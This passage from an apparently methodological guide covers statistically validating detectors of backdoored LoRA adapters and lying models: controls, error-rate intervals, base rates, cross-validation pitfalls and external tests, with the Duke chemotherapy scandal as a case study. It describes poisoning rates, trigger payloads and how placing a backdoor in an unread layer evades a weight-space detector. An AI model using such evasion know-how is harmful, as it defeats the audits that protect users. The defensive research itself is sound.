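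An auditor can compare a classifier's selected features with random ones in a few minutes. If the classifier uses 20 selected weights or latents, the auditor draws 1,000 random sets of 20, fits the same kind of classifier to each and compares the cross-validated scores. If most random sets do about as well, the classifier may still be useful for screening, but the auditor cannot claim that the selected features represent the backdoor. The auditor should then first check for something that affects most of the model, such as the total amount of training. Because the selected set was found by a search, the auditor must repeat the selection inside the cross-validation before comparing its score with those of the random sets.

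### A dead salmon and random networks

Another control is to apply the method to something that cannot have the property. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the analysis found spots in the fish's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests.

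The paper reproduces the effect with a copy of BERT, an early language model, in which all the weights were replaced with random numbers. The input was 300 sentences from film reviews. Some patterns in the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 0.05 level. A correction for the number of tests would probably remove these correlations. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment better than chance under cross-validation, and the correction would not remove this result. A random network still passes on information about which words it received, so a probe can learn from its activations that "awful" tends to appear in negative reviews. The probe's accuracy is real, but it is not evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment in training. The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with a randomised copy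 as well as with chance.

The closest equivalent of the salmon for an audit classifier is a collection in which no model has the flaw. The auditor can divide 40 clean models into two arbitrary groups, label one "flawed" and run the whole analysis. It should find no difference between the groups, and if it regularly finds one, the procedure has a leak. Dividing the clean models by date or computing cluster instead shows how well the classifier can detect those differences.

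*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists partly trained models as possible controls, and these allow a more specific test. Suppose an auditor trains every model on ordinary data for the first half of training, then adds poisoned examples for only some of them. Copies saved at the halfway point cannot contain the backdoor. If the classifier already separates the copies whose models will be backdoored from the rest, it has found a confound.

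### Random directions and the base model

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) combined several of these controls in *The Geometry of Lies*, which looked for directions in a language model's activations that distinguish lies from honest answers. They computed each direction by averaging the activations while the model played deceptive characters and subtracting the average for honest characters. They then scored each new answer by how far its activations lay along that direction. Their method is a probe, but the controls also suit audit classifiers.

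The team also scored the same answers along 1,000 random directions and recorded the range containing the middle 95% of the resulting AUCs. A direction counted as a finding only if its AUC exceeded this range. This is stricter than requiring an AUC above 0.5 when activations vary together, because a random direction then captures some of whatever distinguishes the texts.

The most difficult lies were those in which a model denied knowing something it knew. Checking whether an answer denied knowledge gave an AUC of 0.916 on this dataset without using any activations, so the team also tested only answers with identical wording. On Llama 3.3 70B, 78 lies and 112 honest answers consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." None of the three main role-play directions exceeded the random range on these answers, so their earlier success had come largely from the wording. Another direction,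 built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, separated lies from honest answers with identical wording on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the fourth.

The team also checked whether its choice of characters mattered. It had improved an earlier role-play direction by adding ten characters of its own, most of whom hide what they know or admit ignorance. On Llama, the new direction beat directions built from randomly chosen characters, but its gain over the earlier direction was no larger than adding random characters could produce. An auditor who improves a classifier by adding a carefully chosen group of features can run the same check by adding random groups of the same size instead.

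The last control used models fine-tuned to lie, including one that has information about the user's gender but denies it. Al Zami and colleagues ran the original base model on the fine-tuned model's transcripts and applied the same detector to the base model's activations. If the detector works equally well there, it is responding to the text, since the base model was never trained to lie. If it works only on the fine-tuned model's activations, it is responding to something the fine-tuning changed. The direction based on known and unanswerable questions exceeded the random range by a few hundredths on the Llama version of the gender model and failed on the Mistral version.

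When an audit classifier uses activations recorded while each model writes its own answers, it is important to control for differences in the answers themselves. Flawed models may write longer or more evasive answers, and the activations will reflect that. The auditor can have the base model read all the answers, build a second table from its activations, and run the same cross-validation on both tables. If the scores are equal, the first table gives no evidence of a trace inside the flawed models, and a classifier that reads only the answers might do just as well.

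## What a small test set can show about error rates

A detector can clearly beat chance and still make too many mistakes to be useful. An auditor who wants to screen adapters needs to know how often the detector flags clean models and misses backdoored ones. A few dozen test models are only enough to narrow each rate to a range.

### Exact binomial intervals

Suppose a detector flags none of four clean models. The observed false positive rate is zero, but a detector that flags half of all clean models would also flag none of the four one time in 16. A test on four clean models therefore cannot rule out a false positive rate of 50%.

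The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, gives the range of rates that a result leaves open. For x false positives among n clean models, the upper end of the 95% interval is the rate at which x or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which x or more would occur 2.5% of the time. If there are no false positives, the lower end is zero and the upper end solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so

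p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n).

If a classifier produces no false positives on four clean models, the exact 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate extends up to 60%. With no false positives on 50 clean models, it extends up to 7.1%. With one false positive among 50, the interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, where the upper end is the rate p that solves (1 − p)⁵⁰ + 50p(1 − p)⁴⁹ = 0.025.

| Clean models tested | Upper limit with no false positives | Upper limit with one |
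|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 81% |
| 10 | 31% | 45% |
| 20 | 17% | 25% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 10.6% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 0.56% |

Statisticians call this interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution directly. The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, approximates that distribution with a bell curve and fails when a test finds no errors. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the formula gives a false positive rate of exactly 0%, even after a test on only four models. The exact interval is conservative, meaning that it contains the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests.

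Some researchers report only an upper limit on the error rate and allow a 5% chance that the true rate is higher. If a classifier makes no errors on n test models, this limit is roughly 3/n, or about 6% for 50 models. An auditor comparing two studies should check that both used the same convention.

The same calculation works for missed backdoors. A detector that catches all 50 backdoored models in a test has a true detection rate of at least 92.9%, at the same level of confidence.

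All these figures are valid only if the test models are independent. If 50 clean adapters come from five makers, and the detector always gives the same result for all adapters from the same maker, the test contains only five independent results and the upper limit is 52% instead of 7.1%.

### Thresholds set on clean models

Auditors often set the threshold just above the highest score among their clean models, so that the detector flags none of them. A simple argument gives the false positive rate to expect on new models. Take the n clean models and one new clean model from the same source. Each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to have the highest score, if there are no ties. The new model therefore exceeds the threshold with probability

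1/(n + 1).

This holds for any distribution of scores. With the four clean adapters in Lelle's main collection, the probability is 20%. Lowering it to 1% takes 99 clean models.

The result is an average over many possible sets of clean models, but an auditor has only one. The actual false positive rate exceeds a value r only if none of the n models falls in the highest-scoring fraction r of all clean models, which has probability (1 − r)ⁿ. With 99 clean models, the actual rate still has a 37% chance of being above 1%. An auditor needs 299 clean models to be 95% sure that it is below 1%.

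An auditor who can tolerate more false positives can lower the threshold to the k-th highest score among the n clean models. A new clean model exceeds that threshold with probability k/(n + 1), so with 99 clean models, using the fifth-highest score gives a 5% chance of flagging a new clean model. The lower threshold should catch more backdoored models.

The threshold must be set on clean models that were not used to fit the classifier. Fitting pushes the scores of clean training models down, so a threshold based on them would be too low for new models. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues avoided this by using held-out adapters to set the threshold. These included 80 clean ones, so a threshold at the highest clean score would flag 1/81 of new clean adapters, or 1.2%. They moved the threshold a quarter of the way up the gap between the two classes, which reduces false positives further but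 makes it easier to miss a weak backdoor. The size of the reduction depends on how often clean adapters score unusually high.

### One hundred test adapters without a mistake

That study's classifiers made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 backdoored test adapters for each of three model families, Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Luck cannot explain this, because random scores would rank all 50 backdoored adapters above all 50 clean ones only about once in 10²⁹ tries. For each family, the exact interval puts both the false positive rate and the share of missed backdoors below 7.1%. Pooling the three families gives no false positives among 150 clean adapters and lowers the upper limit to 2.4%, but this limit applies to the average of the three classifiers, and one could be worse than the others.

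The first version of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* shows how easily readers can mistake an observed error rate for the true one. That version covered only Llama and used five features, computed from the sum of the changes to the four attention matrices. The classifier flagged one of 50 clean adapters and missed two of 50 backdoored ones. The abstract gives the false positive rate as less than 2%, but one in 50 is 2%, and the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.05% to 10.6%.

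The improvement on Llama from three errors to none could be luck. If two equally good versions of the classifier were each tested on 100 adapters and made three errors in total, there would be a 12% chance that the first version made all three. If the team reused the Llama test adapters, it had also seen the first classifier's mistakes on them before redesigning the features. The perfect results on Qwen and Gemma are better evidence for the new design.

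The intervals apply only to adapters made in the same way as the test adapters. Both sets used the same two types of trigger, a rare token and a contextual phrase. In the first version, the clean test adapters were trained on four public datasets (Alpaca, Dolly, GSM8K and SQuADv2), which the team had also used for calibration. The test therefore did not show whether the classifier would flag clean adapters trained on other data. In the worst case, the classifier would be either right about all the adapters from a given dataset or wrong about all of them, so the 50 clean adapters would count as four, and the upper limit would be 60%.

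The choice of layer also made the task easier. An ordinary adapter changes many layers of a model, but the adapters in this study changed only layer 21. The team chose that layer by training adapters at up to five depths and three ranks and scoring how well each combination separated the two classes. The score averaged four measures, including a probe's AUC and accuracy, each rescaled so that the worst combination got 0 and the best got 1. At rank 16, layer 21 scored 0.79, layer 27 scored 0.74, layer 3 scored 0.27 and layer 9 scored 0.07.

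The paper does not state which adapters the team used in this comparison. If they included test adapters, the choice of layer leaked information, although picking the best of 15 useless combinations could not have produced a perfect score on 100 adapters. A bigger problem is that a real attacker chooses which layer to change. The low score for layer 9 means that backdoors there were harder to detect than almost anywhere else the team tried. If the attacker changes only layer 9 and the detector reads only layer 21, the detector cannot find the backdoor.

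The paper lists eight datasets for the clean adapters, but neither it nor the overview of the team's code, *LoRA Backdoor Detection from Weights Alone*, names the datasets used for the backdoored ones. Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the backdoored adapters' training data. If those adapters were all trained on a single dataset, for example, the classifier could have learned to recognise that dataset rather than the backdoors. Pairing each backdoored adapter with a clean one trained on the same data, without the poisoning, would rule this out.

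Another of the team's experiments suggests that the backdoor did leave a trace of its own. The backdoors made the model output a word such as "HACKED". The team took the strongest direction of the change to one attention matrix in Llama, listed the 20 tokens it favoured most, and recorded the position of the first token from this word family, or 21 if there was none. The average position was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.35 for adapters with 1% poisoned data, 9.59 for those with 3%, and 4.75 for those with 5%. The payload was therefore often readable in the weights at 3% and 5%, but the 1% adapters hardly differed from clean ones. The classifier still separated the two classes completely, so it must have used something else to detect the weakest backdoors. This could be a subtler trace of the backdoor or a difference in how the team made the adapters.

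The classifier also has to be recalibrated for each model family. Using a simplified set of features on 2,104 adapters, the team found that model family affected the measurements more than the backdoor did. A perfect score on the team's own adapters also does not guarantee success on other people's. When Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tried the first version's method on another team's adapters, its AUC on unfamiliar attacks averaged 0.48.

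### When backdoors are rare

Half of the test adapters in that study were backdoored, but the share on a public website is probably far smaller. Suppose 100 of 100,000 public adapters have a backdoor and a detector catches all of them. If its false positive rate is 7.1%, the highest rate compatible with no false positives among 50, it also flags about 7,100 of the 99,900 clean adapters. Only 1.4% of the adapters it flags would then be backdoored, compared with about 93% in a test set where half the adapters are backdoored.

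The general formula follows from counting both groups. If a fraction b of all adapters are backdoored, and the detector flags a fraction s of those and a fraction f of the clean ones, the share of flags that are right is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

When b is small, this share depends mostly on f. With b = 0.001 and s = 1, the formula gives these values:

| False positive rate | Clean adapters flagged | Flags that are right | Clean test models needed to show it |
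|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1% | 7,093 | 1.4% | 50 |
| 1% | 999 | 9.1% | 368 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% | 3,688 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 91% | 36,887 |

The last column shows how many clean models a detector would have to classify, with no false positives, for the upper limit of the exact interval to fall to the rate in the first column.

The true false positive rate may be far below 7.1%, but a test on 50 clean adapters cannot show whether a detector's flags are almost always right or almost always wrong. An auditor should therefore not remove adapters from a website or accuse their makers based on such a test.

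Even at a false positive rate of 7.1%, the detector could still be useful as a first filter. It would flag about 7,200 of 100,000 adapters, and one in 72 of those would have a backdoor, compared with one in 1,000 overall. If a thorough behavioural test takes five minutes per adapter, testing the flagged ones would take about 600 hours, compared with 8,300 hours for all of them. The behavioural test also has false positives, and if its rate is 7.1% too and its mistakes are independent of the detector's, about 500 clean adapters would be flagged by both. Only 17% of the adapters flagged by both would then have a backdoor. If both tests tend to wrongly flag the same unusual adapters, the second one removes fewer false alarms.

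### Why cross-validation scores vary

An auditor with 40 models doesn't have enough for a separate test set of 50, and so usually relies on cross-validation. The cross-validation score is also uncertain, by more than the binomial distribution implies.

Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, measured this with simulated data from two overlapping classes, which a linear classifier could tell apart with about 75% accuracy. For each simulated dataset, Varoquaux compared the classifier's cross-validated accuracy with its accuracy on 10,000 new examples. The second column of this table gives the range of errors to expect, which Varoquaux based on both simulations and real brain scans. In about one case in ten, the error falls outside this range. The third column gives the corresponding range for testing a finished classifier on the same number of new examples.

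| Examples | Cross-validation | Finished classifier, new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±15 points | ±13 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±7 points |
| 300 | ±6 points | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | ±2 points |

Most of the error in an estimated error rate is sampling noise. The classifier gets each test example either right or wrong, like a coin toss, and 30 tosses don't measure a probability precisely. Cross-validation adds more noise because the classifier changes with the training set. An unusual example also affects the result both when it is tested and whenever it is in a training set.

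Error estimates can be even less reliable on real data. In a public competition to recognise schizophrenia from brain scans, the organisers scored each entry on two groups, one of 30 people and one of 28. Varoquaux found that the two scores commonly differed by up to about 15 percentage points. The median sample size across 642 brain-imaging studies was 89.

Such wide variation also makes it easier for researchers to pick a lucky result. Varoquaux took scans of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in every other session so that the true accuracy was 50%. Almost 50 reasonable versions of the analysis scored between 44% and 52% on all 12 sessions. When only four sessions were used, the best version scored 71%.

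Braga-Neto and Dougherty raised the same problem for gene data in 2004. They found that cross-validation had little bias, but its estimates varied too much in small samples for a single one to be reliable. Xiao, Hua and Dougherty compared cross-validation with and without feature selection, using simulated data and a breast cancer study, and found that feature selection made the estimate's errors vary more. Audit classifiers nearly always involve feature selection, so the ranges in the table may be too narrow for them.

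### Why the spread between folds is not a confidence interval

Many papers report a cross-validated score with an error bar calculated from the scores on separate parts of the data, or folds. The usual calculation divides the standard deviation of the fold scores by the square root of the number of folds. Suppose an auditor tests 40 models in five folds of eight, and the classifier gets 7, 7, 7, 7 and 8 right. The average accuracy is 90%, the standard deviation between folds is 5.6 points and the standard error is 2.5 points. Two standard errors on either side give a range of 85% to 95%.

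With four mistakes in 40 classifications, the exact 95% confidence interval for accuracy is 76% to 97%. This interval is too narrow, because it treats the five classifiers as one fixed classifier and ignores how much the result would change if they were trained on other models.

The fold calculation is not valid because the five folds have overlapping training sets, so they are not independent experiments. Each classifier trains on 32 of the 40 models, and any two classifiers share 24 of them. If a useless weight happens to look informative across the 40 models, all five classifiers will probably rely on it, and the folds will give similar but wrong results.

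The variance formula used earlier for related models shows the size of the effect. Suppose each of K fold scores has variance v and any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is v(1 + (K − 1)r)/K. Correlated scores also lie closer together, so the variance calculated from the fold scores is v(1 − r)/K on average. With ten folds and a correlation of 0.1, the true variance is 2.1 times the calculated one, and the error bar is about 0.7 times as long as it should be. Varoquaux found in simulations that error bars calculated from folds were at best about 0.7 times the correct length. *Validating the Validation* (2019) repeated the simulations with the AUC instead of accuracy and also found that these error bars were often too short, even with well-behaved artificial data and folds of equal size.

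There is no simple correction, because the correlation between folds is unknown and cannot be estimated without bias from a single cross-validation. Repeating the cross-validation with new random splits helps a little by averaging out differences between splits. But an auditor who repeats it 100 times and divides the spread by √100 will get a misleadingly small error bar, because they have not trained any new models. It is safer to report the exact interval as the minimum uncertainty, or to use Varoquaux's ranges as a rough guide.

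### How large a test set should be

Medical statisticians long recommended at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it for testing a finished prediction model. In 2021, Riley and colleagues, who had earlier set the criteria for training sets, proposed calculating the size from how precisely a researcher wants to measure performance. The researcher chooses an acceptable width for the confidence interval of each of these measures:

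- the ratio of observed to predicted cases
- the calibration slope, which is the shrinkage factor S measured on new data
- the AUC
- the net benefit, which weighs correct detections against false alarms at a given threshold.

The calculation also requires the expected share of cases and spread of the predictions. The largest of the four resulting sizes is the minimum for measuring everything precisely. Riley and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the failure of artificial heart valves, which they expected in 1.8% of patients. Measuring the model's calibration and AUC precisely would take 9,835 patients, including 177 with a failed valve. The calibration slope required the most patients, which Riley and colleagues expect to be common.

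An auditor who only needs to rank models can ignore calibration and focus on the AUC. With classes of equal size, a standard formula for the AUC's standard error gives these sizes for a 95% interval with a total width of 0.1:

| Expected AUC | Test models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 302 |
| 0.90 | 158 |
| 0.95 | 80 |

Fewer test models are needed to estimate AUC precisely when the detector is better, but the estimate of its false positive rate can still be imprecise. A test set of 158 models includes only 79 clean ones, and even if the detector flags none of them, its false positive rate could be as high as 4.6%.

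For screening public adapters, it makes sense to test many more clean models than backdoored ones. If the detector makes no mistakes, 36 backdoored models are enough to show that it catches at least 90% of backdoors of that kind, but it takes 368 clean models to show that it flags at most 1% of them. Clean adapters are also easier to get, since the auditor does not have to design a backdoor and check that it works. They should come from many makers, though, because related adapters add less information.

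## Testing on models made by other people

Cross-validation and a held-out test set both estimate how well a classifier will do on new models from the same source as its training models. Even without leaks, this estimate can mislead, because the models that need screening will come from elsewhere and will have different base models, different training recipes and flaws that the auditor never thought of planting. In the thirteenth TrojAI round, where the triggers changed between the training and test models, Huster and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.52. External validation means testing a finished classifier on examples that somebody else produced independently.

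### Two kinds of failure

Suppose a classifier's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for clean models and 3 for backdoored ones, and the auditor sets the threshold at 2. Another laboratory trains all its models for longer, which raises every score by 1.5. An attacker elsewhere uses a subtler backdoor, which centres the backdoored models' scores on 1 instead of 3.

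| Source of the test models | Clean models flagged | Backdoored models flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor's own laboratory | 2.3% | 84% | 0.98 |
| Laboratory with longer training | 31% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Attacker with a subtler backdoor | 2.3% | 16% | 0.76 |

With longer training, the classifier still ranks the models as well as before, and the auditor can reset the threshold with some clean models from the new laboratory. Lelle's adapters of other ranks caused this kind of failure. With the subtler backdoor, no threshold will help much, because the two classes overlap. An external test should report the AUC together with both error rates at the original threshold, because the AUC alone doesn't show the first problem and the false positive rate alone doesn't show the second.

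### A frozen test

An external test is convincing only if the auditor cannot adjust anything after seeing the new models. It could work like this:

1. Write down every step from a model's files to the final verdict, then stop changing it. This covers the software versions, the base model to subtract, the scaling constants, the selected features and their coefficients, the threshold, and what to do with a model that the software cannot read.
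2. Run the frozen pipeline on a few models with known labels and save the scores. Anyone can then check later that the pipeline still gives the same scores and that a high score still means "backdoored".
3. Ask another party to make the test models. Tell them what the classifier is supposed to detect, and let them choose the data, the recipes and the flaws. They should train clean models by every recipe they use for flawed ones.
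4. Let that party check that the flawed models show their flaws, and let it keep the labels.
5. Run the pipeline once and hand over the scores before seeing any labels.
6. Publish the result next to the internal score, however large the drop.

An auditor who changes the classifier after a disappointing result needs a new set of outside models for the next test. The auditor can add the old set to the training data.

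The drop could come from overfitting or a leak, or from differences between the sources. Testing on a few models held back from the auditor's own collection can help separate these causes. Suppose the AUC is 0.95 in cross-validation, 0.93 on the held-back models and 0.70 on the outside models. Overfitting or a leak could account for the first 0.02 of the drop, but the other 0.23 must come from chance or from differences between the sources. The auditor can then train a new classifier on the outside models and cross-validate it. If it also reaches only 0.70, the outside flaws are harder to detect. If it reaches 0.95, the outside flaws are as easy to detect as those in the auditor's own models but appear differently in the features.

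The drop in performance on other people's models is hard to measure with a small test set. With 20 clean and 20 flawed models, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.80 runs from about 0.66 to 0.94, so an apparent fall from 0.90 to 0.80 could be due to chance.

### When no outside set exists

An auditor without outside models can imitate them by holding out one family of models at a time, as in the earlier AuditBench example with behaviours and recipes. The inner loop that picks the settings should also hold out whole families. If it splits the models at random, it will favour settings that work well on familiar families but may not suit a new one.

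Each family's score is worth reporting separately, because an average of 0.85 over five families could mean that every family scored 0.85 or that four scored nearly 1 and one failed. The number of families also limits the conclusion. If the classifier works on all four held-out families, the exact confidence interval for its failure rate on new families still extends up to 60%, however many models each family contains.

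If several teams have published collections of models, the auditor can train on each collection and test on all the others, which statisticians call cross-study validation. The results form a square table. In this invented example, the diagonal holds the cross-validated AUC within each collection:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
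| B | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.96 |

The classifiers average 0.95 on the collection they were trained on (the diagonal) and 0.68 on the other two. A classifier trained on C can easily classify the models in C, but one trained on A or B hardly can. Either the flaws in C's models leave a different trace, or C's makers introduced a confound that the other two collections lack.

Both methods are weaker than testing on models made by other people, because the auditor has usually seen all the data before choosing the features. Model families from one laboratory can also share a confound, and holding out a family does not expose it.

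### The Duke chemotherapy tests

In 2006 the oncologist Anil Potti, the geneticist Joseph Nevins and colleagues at Duke University published tests meant to predict which chemotherapy drug would help a cancer patient. The tests did not work, but the group reported success on independent patients and began to treat people based on that result. They used the NCI-60, a panel of 60 lines of cancer cells that US government laboratories had exposed to every common drug. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and the most resistant cell lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between them, and built a classifier from those genes to use on patients' tumours. The classifier for doxorubicin started from 22 cell lines and over 12,000 gene measurements.

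Colleagues at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas wanted to use the method and asked for help from Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, two statisticians there who had already examined the ovarian cancer blood test. They could not reproduce the results. In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009), they worked backwards from the posted data and published figures to find out what the Duke group had actually done.

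For doxorubicin, the group reported testing the classifier on 122 leukaemia patients, 23 sensitive to the drug and 99 resistant. The study that supplied most of these samples counted 94 sensitive and 28 resistant patients, almost the reverse. Only 84 of the 122 samples were distinct. Four samples appeared four times each, and one of those four was labelled "sensitive" once and "resistant" three times. The group published a correction with a new list of 95 samples, of which 80 were distinct and six had both labels.

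The published gene list for cisplatin was off by one row, so it named the gene next to each one the software had selected in the table. After correcting the shift, Baggerly and Coombes matched 41 of the 45 entries. The other four included ERCC1 and ERCC4, two DNA repair genes. The Duke group had cited these genes as evidence that the classifier made biological sense, since cells that repair DNA well tend to resist cisplatin. The software had not selected them, and two of the four entries referred to measurements that the chip did not make.

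For pemetrexed, the gene list had the same shift, and the labels for sensitive and resistant cell lines were also reversed. Baggerly and Coombes found that the labels switched between sources at least once for every drug on which they had more than one source. A paper on temozolomide, a drug for melanoma, printed the diagram for cisplatin instead.

Another paper claimed to have validated the method in a European breast cancer trial that compared two drug combinations, and suggested that the predictions could have raised the response rate from 44% to 70%. The laboratory had measured all the patients on one combination at a different time and on a different scanner from those on the other, so nobody could separate the effect of the treatment from that of the equipment. The paper's best single predictor, for cyclophosphamide, had a reported AUC of 0.943. When Baggerly and Coombes recomputed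 it as closely as they could, they got 0.348. They also noted that cyclophosphamide does not directly affect cells in a dish, because the body first has to convert it into its active form, so tests on cell lines could not have shown which lines were sensitive to it.

When the two statisticians followed the published method without the mistakes, its predictions were no better than chance.

### From the laboratory to patients

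By then, Duke was using the tests to choose treatments in three clinical trials. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), a report that the US National Cancer Institute requested after the case, gives these enrolment figures:

| Patients | Drugs with a test | Planned | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early breast cancer | docetaxel, doxorubicin | 270 | 56 |
| Advanced lung cancer | cisplatin | 80 | 47 |
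| Early lung cancer | pemetrexed, vinorelbine | 117 | 24 |

Before using the cisplatin classifier on lung cancer patients, the group had reported testing it on ovarian cancer cells and ovarian tumours, but never on lung tumours. Its only reported test of the pemetrexed classifier used 17 lung cancer cell lines. In March 2008, Potti told the National Cancer Institute in a grant application that it was "probably a little bit premature" to use the pemetrexed classifier to select patients. By then, a Duke trial with that classifier as one of its two guides had been open for five months.

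Baggerly and Coombes began writing to the Duke group in November 2006, and *Nature Medicine* printed their criticism a year later with a reply defending the method. Two other journals declined to publish their letters. A medical student also described concerns about the research in a memo more than two years before the affair reached a crisis in 2010. The Cancer Letter (2014) published the memo after Duke officials had claimed they received no such warning.

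Duke suspended the trials in October 2009 and asked two outside statisticians to review the methods. During the review, Baggerly sent the university a report that all the samples in a newly posted validation set were mislabelled. The university did not pass it on to the reviewers, for fear of biasing them. The reviewers concluded that the approach was "viable and likely to succeed", although they could not find a description detailed enough to replicate the results. The trials resumed in early 2010.

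Lisa McShane, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute, then tried to reproduce the cisplatin test and failed. In June 2010, the institute asked for the original raw data. Duke stopped enrolment again in July, after The Cancer Letter reported that Potti had falsely claimed to be a Rhodes Scholar and after more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics researchers had protested to the institute's director. In October, Duke reported that several validation datasets were corrupt. The cisplatin test had predicted the sensitivity of the ovarian cancer cells in the data the group supplied, but not in the original measurements. The university ended all three trials, and journals retracted the main papers.

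In one of the corrupt datasets, 24 wrong labels among 133 breast cancer patients were enough to make the doxorubicin test appear to work, which it did not do with the correct labels. The totals looked right because 12 labels were wrong in each direction, so both the original and the Duke version listed 34 patients who responded to treatment and 99 who did not. If a test is useless and someone swaps the labels of the 12 lowest-scoring responders and the 12 highest-scoring non-responders, its AUC rises from 0.50 to about 0.86. Random mistakes would leave it at 0.50 on average. Even honest mistakes can favour a test, though, because researchers search harder for errors when a result disappoints them.

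The US Office of Research Integrity concluded in 2015 that Potti had "engaged in research misconduct" by falsifying datasets. According to the Duke Chronicle (2015), he agreed to five years of supervision for any research funded by the National Institutes of Health.

How much the tests harmed patients is less clear. Dyer (2015), in *Duke University settles lawsuits alleging that patients were harmed in chemotherapy trials*, reports that patients or their estates filed eight lawsuits alleging unnecessary and harmful chemotherapy, and that Duke settled. The university's ethics board had considered the risk small because the tests only chose between standard treatments. A useless test would choose between them at random, but a working test with reversed labels would steer patients towards the drug less likely to help. Baggerly and Coombes had warned of this for pemetrexed.

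### Locking a test before using it

The Institute of Medicine called it a serious flaw that the group evaluated its classifiers before finalizing them. For example, the 2006 paper used different thresholds for breast and ovarian tumours, so at least one part of the test could still be changed when the group measured its accuracy. Neither that paper nor the one on the European trial stated that the researchers made their predictions without knowing how the patients had responded.

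The report recommends a fixed order of work for any test built from large numbers of molecular measurements. Researchers first develop the classifier, then lock it by recording every computational step and changing nothing afterwards. They confirm it on independent samples without knowing the outcomes, and make the data and code available to others. A clinical laboratory then validates the complete test, including the measurements. The test can cross what the Institute of Medicine calls a "bright line" and enter a trial that evaluates its use for patients only after this validation. If the test is changed later, it has to be validated again.

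Locking the classifier would not have been enough to stop the Duke tests, because a locked classifier still scores well on altered labels. Having someone else hold the labels until the classifier's scores are submitted protects against this. An auditor who downloads another team's models together with their labels and computes the AUC in private has an outside test set but lacks this protection.

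Most of the mistakes Baggerly and Coombes found were simple, such as a shifted row or a switched code, and they suspect such mistakes are common. They blame the habit of storing labels as 0 and 1, apart from the data they belong to. The same errors can occur in an audit pipeline. If the adapters are listed alphabetically and their labels are listed in order of training, every label may end up with the wrong adapter. Storing each label as a word, such as "backdoored", in the same row as the adapter's name and measurements prevents this. So does a fingerprint of each model's files, which also reveals duplicates.

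### Thirty thousand classifiers

While the Duke trials were running, a consortium led by the US Food and Drug Administration was testing whether researchers in general could build reliable classifiers from gene activity. It gave six datasets to 36 teams from universities, companies and government (MAQC Consortium, 2010, *The MicroArray Quality Control (MAQC)-II study of common practices*). The teams built more than 30,000 classifiers to predict 13 properties, called endpoints, such as whether a chemical causes tumours in mice or whether a patient survives.

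The organisers gave the endpoints code letters and did not tell the teams that four of the 13 were controls. Two were the patients' sex, which is easy to predict from gene activity, so failure on them would have revealed a mistake in a team's work. The other two were random labels, which nobody could predict, so doing well on them would have revealed a leak.

Each team submitted a plan of analysis, which other participants and a group of biostatisticians reviewed. The team then built its classifiers on the training data, froze them and nominated its best one for each endpoint. The organisers released the validation samples, without labels, only after that. They had deliberately taken the training and validation samples from different periods instead of splitting one dataset at random, just as a hospital might develop a test on this year's patients and use it on next year's.

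The consortium measured performance by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for guessing and −1 if every prediction is wrong. When the classes are equally large and the classifier makes a share e of mistakes in each, it equals 1 − 2e, so 0.7 corresponds to 85% accuracy and 0.3 to 65%. Seventeen teams analysed every endpoint, and these are the median results of their nominated classifiers on the validation samples:

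| Endpoint | Training samples | Validation samples | Median coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, neuroblastoma patients (control) | 246 | 231 | 0.97 |
| Sex, myeloma patients (control) | 340 | 214 | 0.83 |
| Liver damage in rats | 214 | 204 | 0.82 |
| Oestrogen receptors in breast cancer | 130 | 100 | 0.75 |
| Neuroblastoma, survival without relapse | 239 | 193 | 0.49 |
| Neuroblastoma, survival | 238 | 177 | 0.38 |
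| Chemicals causing liver tumours in rats | 216 | 201 | 0.31 |
| Breast cancer, response to treatment | 130 | 100 | 0.31 |
| Chemicals causing lung tumours in mice | 70 | 88 | 0.19 |
| Myeloma, survival without relapse | 340 | 214 | 0.19 |
| Myeloma, survival | 340 | 214 | 0.13 |
| Random labels, myeloma (control) | 340 | 214 | 0.02 |
| Random labels, neuroblastoma (control) | 246 | 253 | −0.04 |

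The strength of the signal mattered more than the number of samples. With 130 patients, the teams could predict oestrogen receptor status well, but with 340 they could barely predict survival in myeloma. The endpoint explained more than 65% of the variation in validation scores. No other factor, including the type of classifier and the method of selecting features, explained more than 8%.

The 17 teams' average scores on the 11 real endpoints still ranged from 0.26 to 0.53. Experienced industrial teams tended to do best and graduate students worst, partly because of simple mistakes. When the organisers swapped the training and validation sets and had the teams start again, three teams failed to predict the sex of the myeloma patients, probably because of operator errors. A hard endpoint could not have revealed such errors, because low scores are expected there.

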